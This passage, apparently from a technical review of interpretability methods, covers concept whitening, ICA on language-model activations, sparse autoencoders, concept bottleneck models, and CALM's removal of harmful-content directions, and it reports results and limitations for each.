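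An example with two axes shows why the gaps between strengths matter. With strengths of 2 and 1, the picture coordinates have variances of 4 and 1. Rotating both encoders by 45° would give the picture coordinates the covariance matrix [[2.5, 1.5], [1.5, 2.5]], making them correlated. If both strengths were 1, the covariance matrix would be the identity after any rotation, so nothing would single out one pair of axes. Whitening one encoder alone always leaves the rotation undetermined. Concept whitening uses labelled examples to fix the rotation, while here the relation between pictures and text fixes it.

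Zhao and Li tested this on one CLIP model and two others, using 32 dimensions and pictures from 49 classes. A concept classifier trained on one model's coordinates had an accuracy of 0.28 on another's, and 0.92 after a single rotation. With whitening, the first text axis separated animals from flowers and fruit, the second picked out vehicles, the third separated plants from household objects, and the fifth picked out food. Together, the top six axes explained 90% of the variance in whether a thing was natural or man-made, compared with 48% for the main axes of the unwhitened model.

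These axes are broad contrasts. An axis with animals at one end and flowers at the other, for example, represents at least two concepts. Weaker axes can also stay partly mixed where successive axes have similar strengths. On artificial data, the error in an axis was roughly 2.5/(Δ√n), where n is the number of examples and Δ is the smallest gap between successive squared strengths. Reducing the gap from 0.90 to 0.23 raised the error from 0.04 to 0.25.

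A large layer can't have clear gaps between the strengths of all its axes. If the squared strengths fall from 1 towards 0 over 512 axes, the smallest gap is at most 1/512. By the same formula, reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 160 million examples. The constant may differ in real models, but a method that relies on gaps will probably identify a few strong axes and leave many weak ones mixed.

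Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, choose the rotation differently and apply it to language models. Independent component analysis (ICA) whitens a layer's activations, then looks for perpendicular axes whose scores are as far as possible from a normal distribution. Scores along an axis that mixes many independent features tend to be normally distributed, while scores along an axis that responds strongly to a few words and hardly at all to the rest are not.

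Human annotators examined 50 random axes from each of three small language models and found a usable label for 142 of the 150. They were highly confident in 127 labels. A second expert tested those 127 with new prompts and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. For example, one axis in GPT-2 scored about −22 on the word "after" and about −1 with "when" in its place in the same sentence.

This is strong evidence that many axes of a whitened space are readable even if the layer has superposition. But the 142 labels don't show that 95% of axes have one concept each. The sample included only axes on which the search had settled, and the annotators labelled only the positive or negative side of each axis, whichever had the stronger score. Liu and Han note that the other side may need a different label. They also didn't find one axis for each meaning of a word. "Bank" activated several axes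 at once, including ones for finance, places and words that follow "a".

### Removing harmful concepts from a language model

Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content*, use whitening and alignment to change what a language model writes without retraining it. Their method, CALM, works on the output of the last layer before the model chooses its next word. It needs three sets of answers: harmful answers to harmful requests, harmless answers to the same requests, and answers to everyday questions.

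CALM first whitens the answers' activations and removes the average direction of the everyday answers, which mostly reflects general features of language. It then finds the K strongest directions among the harmful answers and the K strongest among the harmless ones, and rotates the space so that each direction lies close to an axis of its own. While the model writes, CALM sets the K harmful axes to zero and reverses the rotation and the whitening. With Q for the rotation and W for the whitening matrix, as before, an activation vector x becomes

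μ + W⁻¹QPQᵀW(x − μ),

where the diagonal matrix P has zeros for the harmful axes and ones elsewhere.

The matrix QPQᵀ depends only on the space that the harmful axes span. Rotating those axes among themselves would remove the same content, so giving each harmful concept its own axis helps people interpret the axes but doesn't change the model's answers.

Belo and colleagues compared CALM with the unmodified models and with ProFS, an earlier method that removes harmful directions without whitening. They tested eight models on four sets of prompts and used another language model to check whether the answers were harmful. The table shows how often CALM gave more harmless answers.

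| Model family | Better than the unmodified model | Better than ProFS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-3 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Gemma 2 | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| All | 23 of 32 | 17 of 32 |

CALM clearly helped the Llama models, but across all models it beat ProFS only about half the time. These counts don't measure how large the differences were.

Removing harmful axes can also raise the perplexity of harmless answers, which means that the model assigns them a lower probability. In the Llama model without instruction training, removing 20 harmful axes doubled the perplexity of harmless answers from 5.3 to 10.6, while that of harmful answers rose from 3.9 to 12.9. The share of requests for which the model assigned a higher probability to the harmful answer than to the harmless one fell from 78% to 45%. ProFS reduced this share to 58% with the same number of directions.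 In the corresponding Gemma model, removing only two axes pushed perplexity above 150 for both harmful and harmless answers, which suggests that the intervention badly damaged the model. Belo and colleagues think they may have used too few examples for whitening.

By the paper's own scoring, CALM won 17 of 24 points on perplexity. But a method could win the point for harmless answers with one value of K, the number of axes, and the point for harmful answers with another. CALM did this on Llama, with 2 and 20 axes, and no single version of it had both advantages.

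CALM's axes also get their names afterwards. Belo and colleagues read the ten answers that scored highest on each axis and wrote a description. They named one axis "No Refusal, Bomb Making and Identity Theft" because its positive values were associated with identity theft and its negative values with bombs. Combining the two topics is harmless if the aim is to remove both, but it means the axis doesn't represent one concept.

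### Adding units instead of rotating them

A sparse autoencoder addresses superposition by using many more units than the layer has. It is a separate network, trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of units, only a few of which are active at once. For an activation vector x, its units have the values

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c),

and a second matrix rebuilds x from f. Here W_enc, b and c are learned weights. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and few active units. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic used this method to split a layer of 512 units in a small language model into more than 4,000 features. People or language models then label the units by looking at the text that activates them.

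Liu and Han report that Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of saved activations. ICA takes much less computation, but it can't find more axes than the layer has dimensions. It was about as good as public autoencoders at concentrating information about a concept in a few units. When they removed a small or moderate number of units, ICA also affected the intended concept more selectively, but autoencoders did as well or better when Liu and Han removed many.

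*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several faults of sparse autoencoders. The activations they rebuild never match the originals exactly, so some of what the model computes has no label. One concept may also split into several narrow units, or a narrow unit may absorb cases that belong to a broader one. For example, an "animal" unit might fail to activate on tigers because a "tiger" unit already covers them.

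*ConceptBasis* measured a similar problem in SpLiCE, which describes a CLIP vector as a combination of a few directions from a large named list. The direction with a concept's exact name had a value of zero for 92.7% of the pictures that showed the concept. For 41 of 174 concepts, it was zero for all of them. A unit named in advance can still stay inactive if other units can rebuild the activations without it.

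Features may not always need to overlap. In *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) fine-tuned a language model around a sparse autoencoder and penalised overlap between the autoencoder's features. The features became almost perpendicular, and performance on the target task hardly changed.

Arora and colleagues question whether autoencoders are needed. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 of the model's own units were enough to account almost completely for its choice between singular and plural verbs, which is about the same number as with autoencoder units. However, this result does not show that each of those units has a single meaning.

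### Labelled units in language models

Researchers can also build labels into a language model or an autoencoder from the start. A concept bottleneck language model works like the bottleneck models for images, but predicts an answer or the next word from a text. This design suits a classifier with few possible answers. In open-ended writing, concepts such as topic and sentiment can't determine, for example, which surname comes next, so the model also needs unlabelled units. Those units can also carry information about the labelled concepts, as the free axes can in concept whitening.

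Another option is to train an autoencoder with an extra loss that makes a chosen unit active exactly when its labelled concept is present. The remaining units can represent everything else. Unlike concept whitening, this method leaves the language model unchanged and allows many more features than the layer has dimensions.

| Method | Number of units | When people choose the names | Where unnamed content goes |
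|---|---|---|---|
| Concept whitening | Same as the layer | Before training | Free axes |
| Concept bottleneck language model | One for each listed concept, sometimes with extra units | Before training | Extra units, leakage into named units, or lost |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many more than the layer | After training | Other units and rebuilding errors |
| Autoencoder with labelled units | Usually more than the layer | Before training, for some units | Unlabelled units and rebuilding errors |

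The extra loss improves purity directly, but it doesn't stop the unlabelled units from also representing the concept. It also can't make the language model use the labelled unit, because the autoencoder is a separate network. A researcher would still need causal tests to check whether the model uses it.

Arora and colleagues note that methods trained with labels often outperform sparse autoencoders. *AxBench* (2025) compares them by having a language model write examples of concepts described in ordinary language, then testing how well each method detects each concept and steers a model with it. Benchmarks of this kind favour methods that use labels, because someone has already chosen the concepts. They don't measure how well a method finds concepts that nobody has listed.

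### Choosing labels in advance or discovering them

Labels chosen in advance are easier to test. If researchers label a unit "airplane" before training, they can predict which new pictures should activate it and measure how often it fails. Someone who names a unit after looking at its top examples still has to test whether the name fits the other examples. Fixed labels also suit people who already know what they need to monitor, such as doctors looking for particular signs of disease.

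But a fixed list can't include a concept that nobody has thought of. Liu and Han found an axis in Gemma 2 for repeated identifiers whose number increases, as in a series of numbered headings, a concept few people would have listed. In the skin-lesion network, the most important axis had no name and seemed to follow the lesion's border. Discovering concepts in the network also means researchers don't have to collect examples of hundreds of concepts before they know whether the network represents them.

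Researchers can use discovery to choose the labels and then test them on new data. *ConceptBasis* collected its concepts from tags on the training pictures, fixed the list, and measured the results on kinds of object that were not in the training data.
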